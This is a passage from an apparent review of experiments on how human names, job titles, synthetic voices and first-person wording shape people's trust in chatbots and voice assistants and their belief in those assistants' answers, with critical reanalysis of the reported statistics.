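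Designers can still learn from this failure that calling a chatbot "Sam" probably won't make it seem much more human in this setting.

Liu and colleagues recruited 381 people and excluded from the analysis 82 who could not recall the assistant's name when asked. The rest remembered the name, so forgetting it can't explain why it had no effect on them. But they only read a short conversation, and a name might matter more to someone who says it aloud every day.

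Everyone also knew that Sam was a chatbot. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers led some participants to believe that a chatbot was a person. Those participants disclosed more and found the conversation more emotionally supportive. Believing that a human is replying may therefore have a large effect, even if giving a human name to something people know is a machine does not.

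### "Charlie" and a brand of chocolate

Voorveld and Araujo asked people to imagine they had invited eight friends to dinner and wanted advice on which chocolate to buy for a dessert. The assistant recommended a made-up brand. Some participants saw a picture of a smart speaker and heard the recommendation in a synthetic female voice. Others heard it from a smartphone or read it on the phone's screen. The assistant was called either "Charlie", a name for both men and women in the country of the study, or "the virtual assistant".

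The name affected several of the answers, which participants gave on seven-point scales.

| Outcome | "Charlie" | No name | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to follow the recommendation | 4.56 | 4.15 | 0.042 |
| Favourable view of the brand | 4.44 | 4.11 | 0.019 |
| Worry about losing autonomy | 3.48 | 4.02 | 0.021 |
| Awareness that the advice might be advertising | 5.47 | 5.19 | 0.088 |

The name had no reliable effect on worries about privacy or security. With six outcomes, a strict correction for multiple tests would require p below about 0.008, and none of the results meets that threshold. The results need replication, especially since Liu and colleagues found no effect of names on disclosure.

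The two studies don't contradict each other, however. Liu and colleagues compared three labels, whereas Voorveld and Araujo compared a name with no name. People might find any named assistant more persuasive than an anonymous one, even one called "Zeta 4". Following advice about chocolate is also a very different decision from revealing an address.

Voorveld and Araujo didn't ask how competent the assistant seemed. People may have thought that Charlie knew more about chocolate, or they may just have liked it more. The lower worry about autonomy doesn't show which explanation is right. The researchers asked whether people feared that the assistant would influence their decisions, limit their freedom of choice or make them dependent on it. Someone who thinks an assistant is very capable could reasonably worry more about its influence, so less worry might even mean that Charlie seemed less powerful.

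The lower worry about autonomy also does not explain why people found Charlie more persuasive, because it did not correlate significantly with either measure of persuasion. People who suspected advertising were slightly less persuaded overall. But those who used Charlie were, if anything, more suspicious, and they were also more willing to buy the chocolate. Voorveld and Araujo conclude that recognising a sales pitch does not protect people from it.

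The evidence that speech itself made people less likely to follow the recommendation is weak. People were more likely to follow it when they read it on a phone (4.63) than when they heard it from a smart speaker (3.97), but these versions differ in device as well as in speech. When the phone spoke the recommendation, the score was 4.47, which did not differ reliably from the score for text. The smart speaker also caused more worry about security than the talking phone did (5.14 compared with 4.37), so people may have been reacting to an unfamiliar microphone in the home rather than to a voice. The voice and the name did not strengthen each other's effects.

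### "Alexa" and "Amazon"

Ostrowski and colleagues ran three studies with 34 families, 92 people in all, aged 4 to 69. Each family sat in front of three talking devices and made 24 requests, such as asking for the weather or a joke, choosing which device to ask each time. Participants then placed chips to show which device best fitted each statement in a set about trust, competence, companionship and emotional engagement.

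In one study, 11 families used an Amazon Echo, a Google Home and Jibo, a small robot that turns towards the person speaking. They woke the Echo by saying "Alexa", its usual wake word. In the next study, another 11 families used the same three devices but woke the Echo by saying "Amazon". The Echo's voice and abilities stayed the same.

The Echo ranked higher for competence when families called it "Alexa" (p < 0.0001), and higher for trust and emotional engagement. Ostrowski told MIT News, in *Hey, Alexa! Are you trustworthy?*, that the change "drastically" affected how competent and companion-like the device seemed, but in the paper the difference in companionship was not statistically significant. "Alexa" also seemed more consistent and predictable, the only one of ten personality traits that differed reliably between the two names. Families used the device about equally often under either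 name, but made more personal requests of "Alexa", such as asking for its opinions.

The experimenters changed the Echo's wake word from a human name to a company's name, but they also reminded the families who made the device. Before the families used the "Amazon" Echo, the experimenters described the company behind each device and introduced Amazon as an electronic commerce and cloud computing company.

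Researchers could separate the first two changes by adding a wake word that is neither a person's name nor a company's, such as "Computer". With the same device and the same introduction throughout, the total effect would then divide into two parts:

"Amazon" − "Alexa" = ("Computer" − "Alexa") + ("Amazon" − "Computer")

Changing the Echo's name from "Alexa" to "Amazon" both removes a human name and adds the company's name. Testing a neutral word such as "Computer" as well separates the two effects. If people rated the Echo's competence 7 out of 10 as "Alexa", 6 as "Computer" and 4 as "Amazon", losing the human name would account for one of the three lost points, and hearing the company's name instead of a neutral word would account for the other two.

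The last of the MIT studies did use "Computer", but on a different device. Twelve families ranked an Echo Show called "Computer" below an Echo Spot called "Alexa" for competence, trust, companionship and emotional engagement, although the same Amazon software answered on both. This fits the idea that a human name makes a device seem more competent even when nobody mentions a company. However, the Show and the Spot have different shapes and screens, and the researchers had fitted the Spot with a rotating flag that sped up when someone called it. Any of these could have affected the rankings.

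Ostrowski attributes the result for "Amazon" to people's awareness of the manufacturer. If that is right, the families were responding to Amazon's reputation rather than to the loss of a human-like cue. A company's name doesn't always put a device at a disadvantage, since the Google Home had its maker's name in both studies and ranked above the "Amazon" Echo for competence and trust.

The rankings make this harder to interpret. If the introduction made Google seem more competent, the Echo could fall behind it without anyone thinking less of the Echo. A separate rating for each device would avoid this problem.

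The two sets of families also differed in Echo ownership. At least five of the 11 families who said "Alexa" already owned an Echo, whereas only three people in the "Amazon" study did. Owners may rank a device higher because they have seen what it can do or because they chose to buy it. Ostrowski and colleagues did not assign families to the two wake words at random, so such differences can't be expected to balance out.

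The very small p-value for competence also makes the evidence look much stronger than it is, because the analysis treated 368 answers from 59 people, about six each, as if every answer came from a different person. A standard correction divides the test statistic by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of answers per person and *r* is how strongly one person's answers resemble each other. If *r* were 0.3, the statistic for competence would fall from 17.68 to about 6.9, and p would be about 0.009. For trust, p would be about 0.04. Ostrowski and colleagues acknowledge that they also did not account for the influence family members have on one another when they discuss the devices. The difference in competence would probably remain statistically significant after a moderate correction.

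Ostrowski also worries that someone who talks to "Alexa" may forget which company receives the recordings. A personal name can then mislead people about who is behind a device, whether or not it changes what they think the device can do.

### Human names in newer experiments

Few experiments vary only whether a system has a human name and then measure how intelligent or competent people think it is. Newer studies usually change other features along with the name. In *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025), for example, the human-like chatbot was called "Jamie" and had a cartoon silhouette of a person, while the other was called "AI-Bot-002" and had a picture of a robot. Any difference in how people rated the two could come from the picture rather than the name.

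Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also combined the name with emoji and informal language. These human-like features did not affect how competent people thought GPT-4o was. The name could still have had a small effect that another feature cancelled out, but nothing in the results suggests this.

*Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, shows that names have received little attention. The experiments it covers on human-like qualities varied conversational style, voice, appearance and how researchers framed the system, with mixed effects on trust. The review does not list names among these qualities.

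*Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) tested eight versions of an AI adviser, using a design that can help separate the effect of a name from that of other cues. Each version had a human photo or a picture of a computer, the name "David" or "bot#15789", and a human-like or machine-like writing style. The version with all three human-like cues seemed the most human, scoring 0.650 points higher than the version with the same photo and name but machine-like writing, and 0.572 points higher than the version with no human-like cues.

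Subtracting one difference from the other gives the effect of the photo and name alone. The adviser with a human face, the name "David" and machine-like writing scored 0.078 points lower than the one that was machine-like in every respect. That gap is too small to mean much, but it gives no sign that a name and photo make a stiff, procedural writer seem more human. The result agrees with that of Liu and colleagues, whose chatbot said the same things under each name. Both studies concern how human a system seems, though, and a name could affect how competent people think it is in some other way.

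### Assistants, managers and analysts

A job title describes what the system is supposed to do, so it can imply ability in a way that a personal name like "Sam" does not. "Teacher", for example, implies knowledge of a subject. Someone who expects more of an AI "teacher" than of an AI "teaching assistant" may simply believe the maker's description, as players in the typed picture-matching game believed a start-up screen that said "Advanced version".

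Yanit tested titles in three online experiments. In each, participants read a description of an AI service that called it an assistant or gave it a higher title, then rated its competence on four items: competent, skillful, intelligent and capable. "Nina", a service for office work, was called a task assistant or a task manager. "PAI" was called a teaching assistant or a teacher. "Orchid", which helped people improve their credit scores, was called a credit assistant or a credit analyst. The described functions stayed the same under both titles, and participants did not use the service.

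A separate group of 313 people had rated how critical each kind of task was, meaning how personal it was and how much harm a failure might do. The table shows these ratings along with the results. All scales run from 1 to 7.

| Task | Criticality | Willingness to use an "assistant" | Willingness to use the higher title | Estimated change in competence with the higher title |
|---|---|---|---|---|
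| Office work (manager) | 4.54 | 5.14 | 5.46 | +0.37 |
| Teaching (teacher) | 4.98 | 5.22 | 5.54 | +0.39 |
| Credit scores (analyst) | 5.44 | 5.02 | 4.63 | −0.20 |

People preferred the manager and the teacher to their assistants, but preferred the credit assistant to the credit analyst. All three differences in willingness were small but statistically significant, with p-values between 0.03 and 0.04.

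The estimates for competence come from Yanit's mediation analysis. Each adds the direct part of a title's effect to the part that passes through perceived human-likeness. The title "manager" raised human-likeness by 0.46 points, each point of human-likeness went with 0.40 points of competence, and the direct part was 0.19:

0.19 + (0.46 × 0.40) ≈ 0.37

Judging from the spread of the ratings, the margin of error is about a quarter of a point for the manager and the teacher, so both titles probably made the AI seem more competent. For the analyst, the margin is slightly larger than the estimated fall of 0.20 in rated competence, so the title "credit analyst" may not have made Orchid seem less competent, although it did make people less willing to use it.

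Yanit argues that titles make an AI seem more competent by making it seem more human, because the direct effect of titles on perceived competence was not statistically significant in any of the experiments. But for the manager and the teacher, the direct effect was about half of the total effect, and the experiments were too small to rule it out. The two ratings also overlap, because participants rated human-likeness on a scale that included whether the AI could think and tell right from wrong, which is close to rating its intelligence. They gave both ratings in the same questionnaire, so it is equally possible that the AI seemed more human because it seemed more competent.

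To explain why the preference reversed, Yanit proposes that when little is at stake, people weigh a title carefully and take a higher one as a sign of expertise. When a mistake could hurt them, they feel vulnerable and look for an ally, which the word "assistant" suggests. They may also resent a machine that outranks them and see it as less human in order to protect their own status.

The reversal itself is unlikely to be due to chance. The higher title raised willingness by 0.32 points for office work and lowered it by 0.31 for credit, after adjustment for how realistic people found the description of Orchid. The two effects differ by 0.63 points, with a margin of error of about 0.4.

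However, criticality is only one possible cause, because the experiments also used different titles. A manager or a teacher usually works for the person being helped, but a credit analyst often works for a lender and decides whether someone is a good risk. People may have suspected that the analyst was serving the lender's interests. This would fit with the finding that the title "analyst" increased perceived risk by 0.31 points even after accounting for human-likeness, since the risk scale included statements that the AI would work against the user or exploit them.

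The tasks also differed less in criticality than the labels "low" and "high" suggest. Office work and credit scores were only 0.90 points apart, and both were above the midpoint of the scale. Yanit recognises that criticality needs a direct test. An experiment could keep the titles "credit assistant" and "credit analyst" and vary only the stakes, for example by asking some people to imagine checking their score out of curiosity and others to imagine applying for a mortgage.

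Earlier research that Yanit reviews also found that titles can raise expectations. In an experiment by Jeon (2022) on customer service for sportswear, an AI with a higher-status title seemed more knowledgeable and likeable. In several other studies, people considered a system more competent when its title was "specialist" rather than "generalist". This last result doesn't require human-likeness, since people also expect a bread knife to cut bread better than a penknife.

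These titles were given without any improvement to the software. Yanit notes that a title costs a developer far less than technical improvements, but warns that it could lead people to trust an AI's mistakes, particularly in fields such as healthcare. Yet Yanit also suggests that a company could call the same customer service chatbot a "manager" for routine enquiries and an "assistant" for complex or urgent ones, which would give it the more impressive title for the easier work.

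## Chatbot answers read aloud

A company can add a voice to a chatbot without changing its answers, and many chatbots now read aloud the same words they display. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people think answers are more accurate when they hear them as well as read them, and whether it matters if the chatbot calls itself "I".

### Twenty questions to a simulated chatbot

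The 2,165 participants were adults in the United States, aged 18 to 90. Each clicked a button to ask 20 ready-made questions, four each about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. The "language model" was a simulation, and everyone received the same prepared answers. About half the participants only read them, while the others also heard a synthetic female voice read them aloud. Within each group, the answers began "Here's what I found" for half the participants and "Here's what the system found" for the other half.

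The voice made the system seem slightly more human, raising its anthropomorphism score by about 0.7 points out of 25, roughly a sixth of the typical spread between people (d ≈ 0.17). The score is the sum of five ratings, including machine-like/human-like, unconscious/conscious and incompetent/competent. Cohn and colleagues report only the total, so the voice may have made the system seem more competent, more lifelike or both.

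The voice had no reliable effect on how trustworthy people found the system overall. People who gave it a higher anthropomorphism score trusted it more, but partly because the score includes competence, which is itself a reason for trust.

### Belief in the answers

After each answer, participants rated its accuracy on a four-step scale from "not at all accurate" to "completely accurate". These ratings are closer to a measure of perceived capability than ratings of liking are, because someone can enjoy talking to a chatbot and still expect it to be wrong. But they only cover answers already given, and people may not expect the same success on harder questions.

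Participants who heard the voice rated answers as more accurate. The table shows the chance that a typical participant would call an answer "completely accurate", calculated from Cohn and colleagues' published coefficients.

| Topic | Text only | Text and speech |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 36% | 43% |
| Cooking | 31% | 37% |
| Travel | 30% | 34% |
| Careers | 42% | 46% |
| Medication | 28% | 29% |
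| Average topic | 33% | 38% |

The effect is small, and less certain than the published analysis suggests. Cohn and colleagues report a standard error of only 0.004 for the voice's coefficient of 0.10. Each person used just one version of the system, so differences between people limit how precisely anyone can estimate the effect. Using the variance between participants that the researchers report, the standard error should be at least:

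√(2.44 / 2,165) ≈ 0.034

The same calculation gives an error of 0.03 for the risk ratings and 0.04 for the question about checking answers, both of which match the published errors. With an error of about 0.035, the p-value for accuracy would be around 0.006. The voice probably raised belief in the answers, but the differences between topics are also less certain than they look.

Speech did not reliably affect the other two ratings. For one of them, people rated how risky it would be if the system got the information wrong. That rating is about the consequences of a mistake, so people could think a mistake had become less likely and still give the same rating.

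The other question was whether participants would check the answer against other sources, which is closer to measuring reliance. For a typical participant, the voice could have lowered the chance of a "yes" by as much as five percentage points or raised it by as much as two. The voice raised the chance of a "completely accurate" rating by only about four points, so an effect of similar size on checking could easily have gone unnoticed.

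Cohn and colleagues did not vary whether the answers were correct or compare the ratings with a correctness score, so the experiment can't show whether the extra belief was deserved, as with the car Iris. Some answers could mislead listeners. One describes peanut oil as "typically safe" for people with a peanut allergy because it is highly refined, but unrefined peanut oil can cause a reaction.

### "I" and "the system"

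Saying "I" did not make the system seem more human, and it had no overall effect on accuracy ratings. People rated medication answers slightly more accurate with "I" and career answers slightly less accurate. In both cases, the chance of a "completely accurate" rating changed by only about two percentage points. "I" also made medication answers seem less risky to rely on and career answers seem riskier.

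Cohn and colleagues suggest that using the word "I" may make a system sound like an expert when it gives detailed medical facts, but sound as if it is offering an opinion when it discusses careers. They had not predicted this reversal, so it needs a new test.

The pronoun was also easy to miss because it appeared only in the opening phrase, which was the same every time. As with the chatbot called "Sam", the cue didn't make the system seem more human, so it was a poor test of the effects of seeming human. A chatbot that says "I think" or "I'm not sure" throughout a conversation might have a different effect.

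### Errors that listeners miss

In *Is Hearing Really Believing?*, Gaiser and Utz (2024) told people in Germany that they were either seeing results from a new search engine or hearing them from a new smart speaker. Each person received six answers, three accurate and three containing false information, such as advice to feed a wolf if you meet one. Participants rated how authentic, believable and accurate each answer was on scales from 1 to 7.

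Participants found the same answers more credible when they heard them than when they read them. The average credibility rating was 5.66 for speech and 5.44 for text among the 399 people in the first experiment, and 5.75 and 5.54 among the 398 in the second. False information also lowered credibility less in speech. It reduced the rating of a spoken answer by an estimated 0.36 points in the first experiment and 0.31 in the second, compared with 0.57 and 0.50 for a written answer.

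Listeners were therefore worse than readers at telling true answers from false ones. Both groups showed little scepticism, since false answers averaged above 5 out of 7 whether heard or read.

In both experiments, listeners also rated spoken answers without a source about as highly as those credited to a reputable one. Smart speakers often leave out the source, so this could matter in ordinary use.

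Utz gives two reasons for the effect of speech. People in a conversation usually assume that what they hear is true, and speech is harder to process than writing, which they can reread to look for inconsistencies. The second reason doesn't depend on how human the voice sounds. Listeners couldn't reread what a flat robotic voice said either, so they might miss just as many errors.

The voice raised accuracy ratings in Cohn's experiment even though everyone could reread the text, so the fact that spoken words disappear can't explain the effect. People may have responded to the voice socially, or paid more attention to answers they heard and read at the same time.

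In *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) tested the role of conversation by adding a written chatbot to the comparison. Across two experiments, 1,222 people received the same information as a static encyclopaedia entry, as chatbot text that appeared as if it were being typed, or as speech from a voice assistant. Half of the passages contained errors or internal contradictions.

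In both experiments, people were worse at telling accurate passages from faulty ones when they heard them than when they read the encyclopaedia. The results for chatbot text were less consistent. In the first experiment, people did better with it than with speech, and about as well as with the encyclopaedia. In the second, they did no better with it than with speech, and worse than with the encyclopaedia. Switching a chatbot from text to speech may therefore make errors harder to notice, but text presented as a conversation can have a similar effect.

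People did not rate the voice as more like an intelligent being than the written chatbot. On Anderl and colleagues' seven-point scale, the chatbot scored 3.72 and 3.53 in the two experiments, the voice 3.41 and 3.26, and the encyclopaedia about 2.5. People also found the voice harder to follow than either kind of text. It therefore seems more likely that people found the voice more credible in the first experiment because they missed errors than because it gave a stronger impression of a mind.

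Missed errors are a particular problem for people who can't look at a screen. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (2026), a study of an audio and touch map for blind and low-vision readers, describes how they may check a machine's answers by testing it on something they already know, asking a sighted person or using a second device. The spoken answer is gone by the time they do this.

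*Hearing is Believing?* (2026), a news item from the German research institute IWM, summarises Gaiser's doctoral thesis, which proposes interactive tools for verifying spoken answers. Gaiser, who studied smart speakers at the institute, adds that such tools work only if people use them instead of accepting the first answer, which most smart speaker users rarely question.

### American and British voices

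Pycha and Zellou (2024), in *The influence of accent and device usage on perceived credibility*, tested whether some voices are more convincing than others, which comparisons of speech with text can't show. They compared synthetic voices with American and British accents, using four voices for each accent from Amazon's text-to-speech software. The 199 participants, all native speakers of American English and mostly university students, each listened to eight search results, half of them accurate and half containing errors.

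The British accent made no difference to ratings of accurate information, which averaged 70.0 on a scale from 1 to 100 in both accents, but it raised ratings of inaccurate information from 58.2 to 61.9. The gap between accurate and inaccurate answers was therefore about 12 points with American voices and 8 with British ones (p < 0.05). If the result is reliable, the accent improved ratings only when the answers were inaccurate.

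However, the corresponding results for how believable and authentic the information seemed were not significant. Pycha and Zellou tested several possible effects on each of eight ratings, so a few results just below the 0.05 threshold could be due to chance.

Listeners also rated how competent each voice seemed. British voices averaged 62.9 and American voices 56.8, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only four voices per accent, one or two especially capable-sounding speakers could produce a six-point gap, so more voices are needed to tell whether the accent itself suggests competence. The same voices seemed more competent when they gave accurate information, so listeners weren't judging by sound alone.

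Experience may reduce the influence of an accent. People who never or rarely used voice assistants rated British answers 3.7 points more accurate than American ones, while those who used them at least monthly showed no such preference. This fits the idea that people start by applying what they know about human speakers and adjust as they learn about machines. But frequent users also found the voices more trustworthy in general, and people who trust assistants may use them more.

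### Changing an answer on an assistant's advice

People can rate an answer as believable and still ignore it. In *Trust Me on This One*, Schreuter, van der Putten and Lamers (2021) measured what people did with advice. At Leiden University in the Netherlands, they had 163 people take an online quiz of 20 multiple-choice questions. After participants first answered each question, a simulated assistant offered a hint, and they could then change their answer. The assistant gave its hints as text, in a robotic text-to-speech voice or in recordings of an actor.

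The hints never confirmed an answer, even a correct one. For example, when asked how many rings are on the Olympic flag, the assistant said that the rings represent continents and that there are seven continents. Someone who knew that the flag has five rings might begin to doubt it.

| Assistant | Answers changed | Equivalent in a 20-question quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 19.4% | 3.9 |
| Robotic voice | 23.1% | 4.6 |
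| Human voice | 30.0% | 6.0 |

Only the difference between text and the human voice was statistically significant (p = 0.021). The human voice led to 6.9 points more changes than the robotic one, but the margin of error was about 9 points, so its influence could have been anywhere from slightly weaker to much stronger. Schreuter and colleagues cite an earlier trivia experiment by Lee (2010) in which people did follow a human-sounding voice more than a robotic one.

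The actor also added an occasional "oh" or "uhm" to sound more human, so the two voices differed in conversational style as well as sound. The recordings played automatically, whereas people could easily skip a written hint. This difference could make speech more influential without making the assistant seem more knowledgeable.

Schreuter and colleagues counted every changed answer, including changes from wrong to right, so the percentages measure how much the assistant influenced people, not how often it misled them. Someone who hears "I think the answer is incorrect" may also pick another option out of self-doubt, rather than because they think the assistant is especially capable. Participants who said they knew about AI changed their answers less often, perhaps because they expected less of the assistant.

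Speech can also influence choices that have no right answer. According to ScienceBlog, Mariadassou, Bechler and Levav found that spoken recommendations for products such as brownies, blenders and beer influenced people more than the same recommendations in text. Some recordings imitated a smart speaker. As with Charlie's advice about chocolate, this is evidence of persuasion rather than of perceived capability.

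### Belief rates for true and false answers

A master's thesis at RWTH Aachen University in Germany allows a comparison between reading and hearing a chatbot's answers, which most of these studies lack. Lavnikevich (2026), *Investigating the Effects of Response Times in Human-AI Communication on User Perception*, mainly tested whether a pause before an answer affects belief in it, and found no reliable effect. Participants said whether they believed each of 100 answers from a simulated AI, knowing in advance that exactly half were false. One group of 36 people read the answers, and another group of 34 heard them in a synthetic voice that its maker describes as warm and trustworthy.

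Because people answered yes or no, subtracting the share of true answers from the share they believed gives the inflation directly.

| | Text | Voice |
|---|---|---|
| True answers believed | 72.6% | 74.5% |
| False answers believed | 56.6% | 61.8% |
| All answers believed | 64.7% | 68.2% |
| Inflation (50% of answers were true) | +14.7 points | +18.2 points |

Both groups overestimated the AI, even though they knew how often it was right. The voice group overestimated it by 3.5 points more, but the margin of error for this difference is about 5 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Most of the overestimation occurred without a voice.

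Listeners were more confident in their decisions than readers, averaging 4.38 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.7, although they judged slightly fewer answers correctly (56.4% compared with 58.1%). The gap in confidence is probably too large to be chance, but the voice may not have caused it. Lavnikevich ran the two studies separately and did not randomly assign people to text or voice. Readers also had 13 seconds to read an answer and decide, while listeners had 7 seconds just to decide.

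Some listeners said the confident voice made them more inclined to accept an answer when they weren't sure. But 73.5% said the voice influenced them little or not at all, and most in both groups said they relied on what they already knew. People may not notice such an influence, so these reports don't show whether the voice affected them.

The thesis and Cohn's experiment both used a simulated AI. Tessitore et al. used the real ChatGPT and had people complete story-based tasks with it in speech or text. The two groups did not differ significantly in how truthful they thought it was, how much they doubted its accuracy or how useful they found it. The speech group expressed more trust in technological systems in general (p = 0.019, d = 0.59). But this was one of nine questions, and the difference would not be significant after a strict correction for nine tests.

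The lack of a difference in perceived truthfulness is weak evidence that none exists. If the two groups were equal in size, the reported p-value and *d* imply that about 65 people took part. With so few people, the margin of error for *d* is roughly 0.5 either way, so a study of this size would usually miss an effect as large as the one Gaiser and Utz found for credibility, about 0.25.

A real chatbot also makes the comparison harder to control, because it may word its answers differently each time, and its spoken and written versions may differ in accuracy. Researchers could avoid this by recording real answers, checking them, and then randomly assigning people to read them, hear them in a robotic voice or hear them in a human-sounding one. Participants could then estimate the probability that each answer was right, as people did in Steyvers and colleagues' study of written answers.

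## Human-sounding assistants that help well or badly

Participants in most of the experiments so far had little chance to find out how good the system was. Researchers need to vary both an assistant's voice and its performance to learn whether the voice still affects people's opinions once they have seen the assistant work.

### A talking adviser for a puzzle

In *How voice and helpfulness shape perceptions in human–agent teams*, Westby, Radke and colleagues (2024) gave 20 teams a difficult puzzle and an adviser called the Puzzle Master. The 69 participants, mostly young adults recruited around universities, worked in teams of three or four over a video call. They had 40 minutes to work out the rules behind five curses on treasure chests and then decode a secret word, with seven milestones along the way.

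The experimenter introduced the Puzzle Master as an AI assistant, but it only played six recorded clues at fixed times. Half the teams heard true clues, for example that the "octopus" curse had to do with the separation between gems. The other half heard false ones, such as that it had to do with the gems' sizes. Within each half, some teams heard a voice actor and others heard robotic text-to-speech, with five teams for each combination.

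Participants then rated the adviser on the Godspeed scales for anthropomorphism, animacy (seeming alive and acting of its own accord) and intelligence, and on six statements about trust. The table, calculated from the published regression, shows how many points higher each version scored than the robotic adviser with false clues.

| Score (possible range) | Human voice, false clues | Robotic voice, true clues | Human voice, true clues |
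|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism (5 to 25) | +2.5 | +3.5 | +1.2 |
| Animacy (5 to 25) | +3.5 | +4.0 | +0.9 |
| Intelligence (5 to 25) | +2.4 | +6.5 | +4.9 |
| Trust (6 to 30) | +1.9 | +15.6 | +14.3 |

On the first two scales, the effect of the voice depended on the clues. For anthropomorphism, the regression gives:

effect of the human voice = 2.53 − 4.88 × H

Here *H* is 1 if the clues were true and 0 if they were false. The human voice made the bad adviser seem more human by 2.53 points and the good one seem less human by 2.35. It also raised the bad adviser's animacy rating by 3.47 points and lowered the good one's by 3.01.

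Westby and colleagues suggest that people expected an adviser with a human voice to struggle with the puzzle as they did (only three teams finished it), and expected one with a robotic voice to be more like an oracle. An adviser that broke either expectation seemed less human. The researchers did not ask participants what they had expected, so this explanation remains a guess.

The clues affected trust much more than the voice did. With the robotic voice, true clues raised the trust score by 15.6 of a possible 24 points. Using a human voice had no reliable effect on the score (p = 0.41). The score is good evidence of what people thought of the Puzzle Master's ability, because most of the trust statements are about capability, such as that it was competent and gave helpful clues.

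The result for intelligence is less clear. Westby and colleagues report no significant effect of voice (p = 0.18), but that test covered only the teams given false clues. In those teams, the human voice raised the intelligence score by 2.4 points, with a margin of error of about 3.5. The true effect could be zero, or nearly as large as the 6.5 points that the robotic adviser gained from giving true clues.

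True clues also raised the human-voiced adviser's intelligence score by only 2.5 points. If the difference between 6.5 and 2.5 is real, the human voice made it harder to tell a good adviser from a bad one. Similarly, Gaiser and Utz's listeners were worse than readers at noticing false answers. A difference this large would occur by chance about one time in twelve, so the experiment needs repeating with more teams.

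The experiment also cannot show that an early effect of the voice wore off, because participants gave their ratings only at the end. Westby and colleagues saw some teams grow suspicious when a false clue arrived for a step they had already solved, or when they repeatedly failed to make a clue work. After 30 minutes, teams with true clues were 1.4 milestones ahead (p = 0.015). By the end, the lead was 1.2 milestones and no longer statistically significant, but it had hardly shrunk, so this is weak evidence that the other teams had caught up.

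Westby and colleagues also cite an experiment by Kulms and Kopp (2019) in which the adviser's appearance still mattered after people had some experience with it. People played three rounds of a puzzle game with an adviser presented as a computer, a virtual character or a human. They asked for more advice when the advice was good, whatever the adviser looked like, but trusted the computer less than the other two. That fits the Dutch railway experiment, in which students seemed to learn an agent's limits more slowly when it was human-like.

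### A travel agent described as a toddler

To see how expectations change with use, researchers need to ask people the same questions before and after. Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues did this in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), using a typed agent that helped people choose flights and a hotel. Hidden customer-support workers wrote the agent's replies without knowing how the researchers had described it to each participant.

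Some participants read that the agent was modelled on a "toddler" or an "inexperienced teenager", and others that it was modelled on a "trained professional travel assistant" or a "shrewd travel executive". Unlike a voice, these descriptions directly suggest a level of ability, as the job titles in Yanit's experiments did. The table shows average answers on scales from 1 to 5. The first three rows come from a study with 140 participants, some of whom read no description. The last row comes from 80 other people who read a description but never used the agent.

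| Question | Described as less competent | Described as more competent |
|---|---|---|
| How usable will it be? (before use) | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| How usable was it? (after use) | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Would you go on using it? (after use) | 4.25 | 3.42 |
| Would you try it? (never used it) | 1.50 | 2.95 |

People who read a high-competence description expected more of the agent and were more eager to try it, but thought less of it after using it. Khadpe and colleagues explain this with contrast theory, in which people judge an experience by how far it departs from what they expected. Under the rival assimilation theory, people see what they expect to see, so they should also have rated the "professional" higher after using it.

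On average, the "professional" did better than people expected, although contrast theory suggests that it disappointed them. Its usability score rose from 3.10 to 3.58, a gain of 0.48 points, while the "toddler" and the "teenager" exceeded expectations by 1.61 points. The "professional" also scored above the midpoint of the scale, so Stanford HAI's *How to Build a Likable Chatbot* (2021), an article by one of the researchers, goes too far in concluding that people will view an agent negatively if it projects high competence, however good it is.

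People may also have judged the agents by different standards. Someone who gives a "toddler" 4 out of 5 for booking a flight may mean that it did very well for a toddler, and may still expect a professional to do better next time. A second study, with 120 participants, is consistent with this. Willingness to keep using the agent was 4.42 for the "toddler", but between 3.35 and 3.55 for a "young student", a "recent graduate" and a "trained professional", although these three had scored quite differently on competence in pre-tests. If ratings depended smoothly on the gap between expectation and experience, the "young student" should have scored clearly higher than the "trained professional".

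The usability questions covered frustration, ease of use, time spent correcting things and whether the agent met people's requirements. Only the last two come close to measuring what people thought the agent could do. The agent performed at a human level throughout, so the experiment can't show what happens when a "professional" agent fails half the time.

Voices may produce a similar contrast. In *The impact of voice on trust attributions*, Torre (2017) had people repeatedly play an investment game, in which a player hands over money and finds out how much the partner returns. The partners spoke, and their behaviour was more or less trustworthy. If a partner's voice had sounded especially trustworthy, players rewarded the partner when it behaved well but punished it when it didn't. Torre calls this a "congruency effect" and concludes that a first impression from a voice may be a poor guide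 to later trust. However, the game measures trust in a partner's honesty, not belief in its ability.

### What phone users stopped asking for

The studies by Khadpe and colleagues lasted about 15 minutes, but owners of early phone assistants had months to adjust their expectations. For *Like Having a Really Bad PA* (2016), Luger and Sellen interviewed 14 regular users of Siri, Google Now and Microsoft's Cortana between November 2014 and February 2015.

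These users had expected an assistant to understand whole sentences and to remember what they had just asked. When someone asked about today's weather and then "what about tomorrow", the assistant offered to search the web for that phrase. People with less technical knowledge had expected the most and were more likely to blame themselves when a request failed.

All but one of the users in Luger and Sellen's study began by playing with the assistant, asking for jokes or looking for the funny replies its makers had hidden in it. The researchers argue that these jokes suggested more social intelligence than the assistants had. One woman recalled that Siri "nailed the jokes" but otherwise struggled to understand her. A prepared joke needs only a trigger phrase, so it doesn't show that the software can handle an unexpected request.

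Users then tried more serious tests. One man told Siri who his parents were, then asked it to remind him to call his mother when he reached his father's house. Most users gradually shortened their requests to keywords, spoke more slowly or changed their accent. They gave up on an important task if it failed repeatedly, usually between two and six times. One man stopped asking Siri to book cinema tickets. Most wouldn't let an assistant send a long email, or make a call in case it rang the wrong person. They kept using it for the weather, reminders and alarms, and checked the screen after anything complicated.

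Some people still attributed human qualities to the assistant after their expectations of it fell. One woman had concluded that Siri was "always going to be rubbish", yet swore that it had once answered her sarcasm in an equally sarcastic tone. Research on the Partner Modelling Questionnaire found the same separation between competence and human-likeness.

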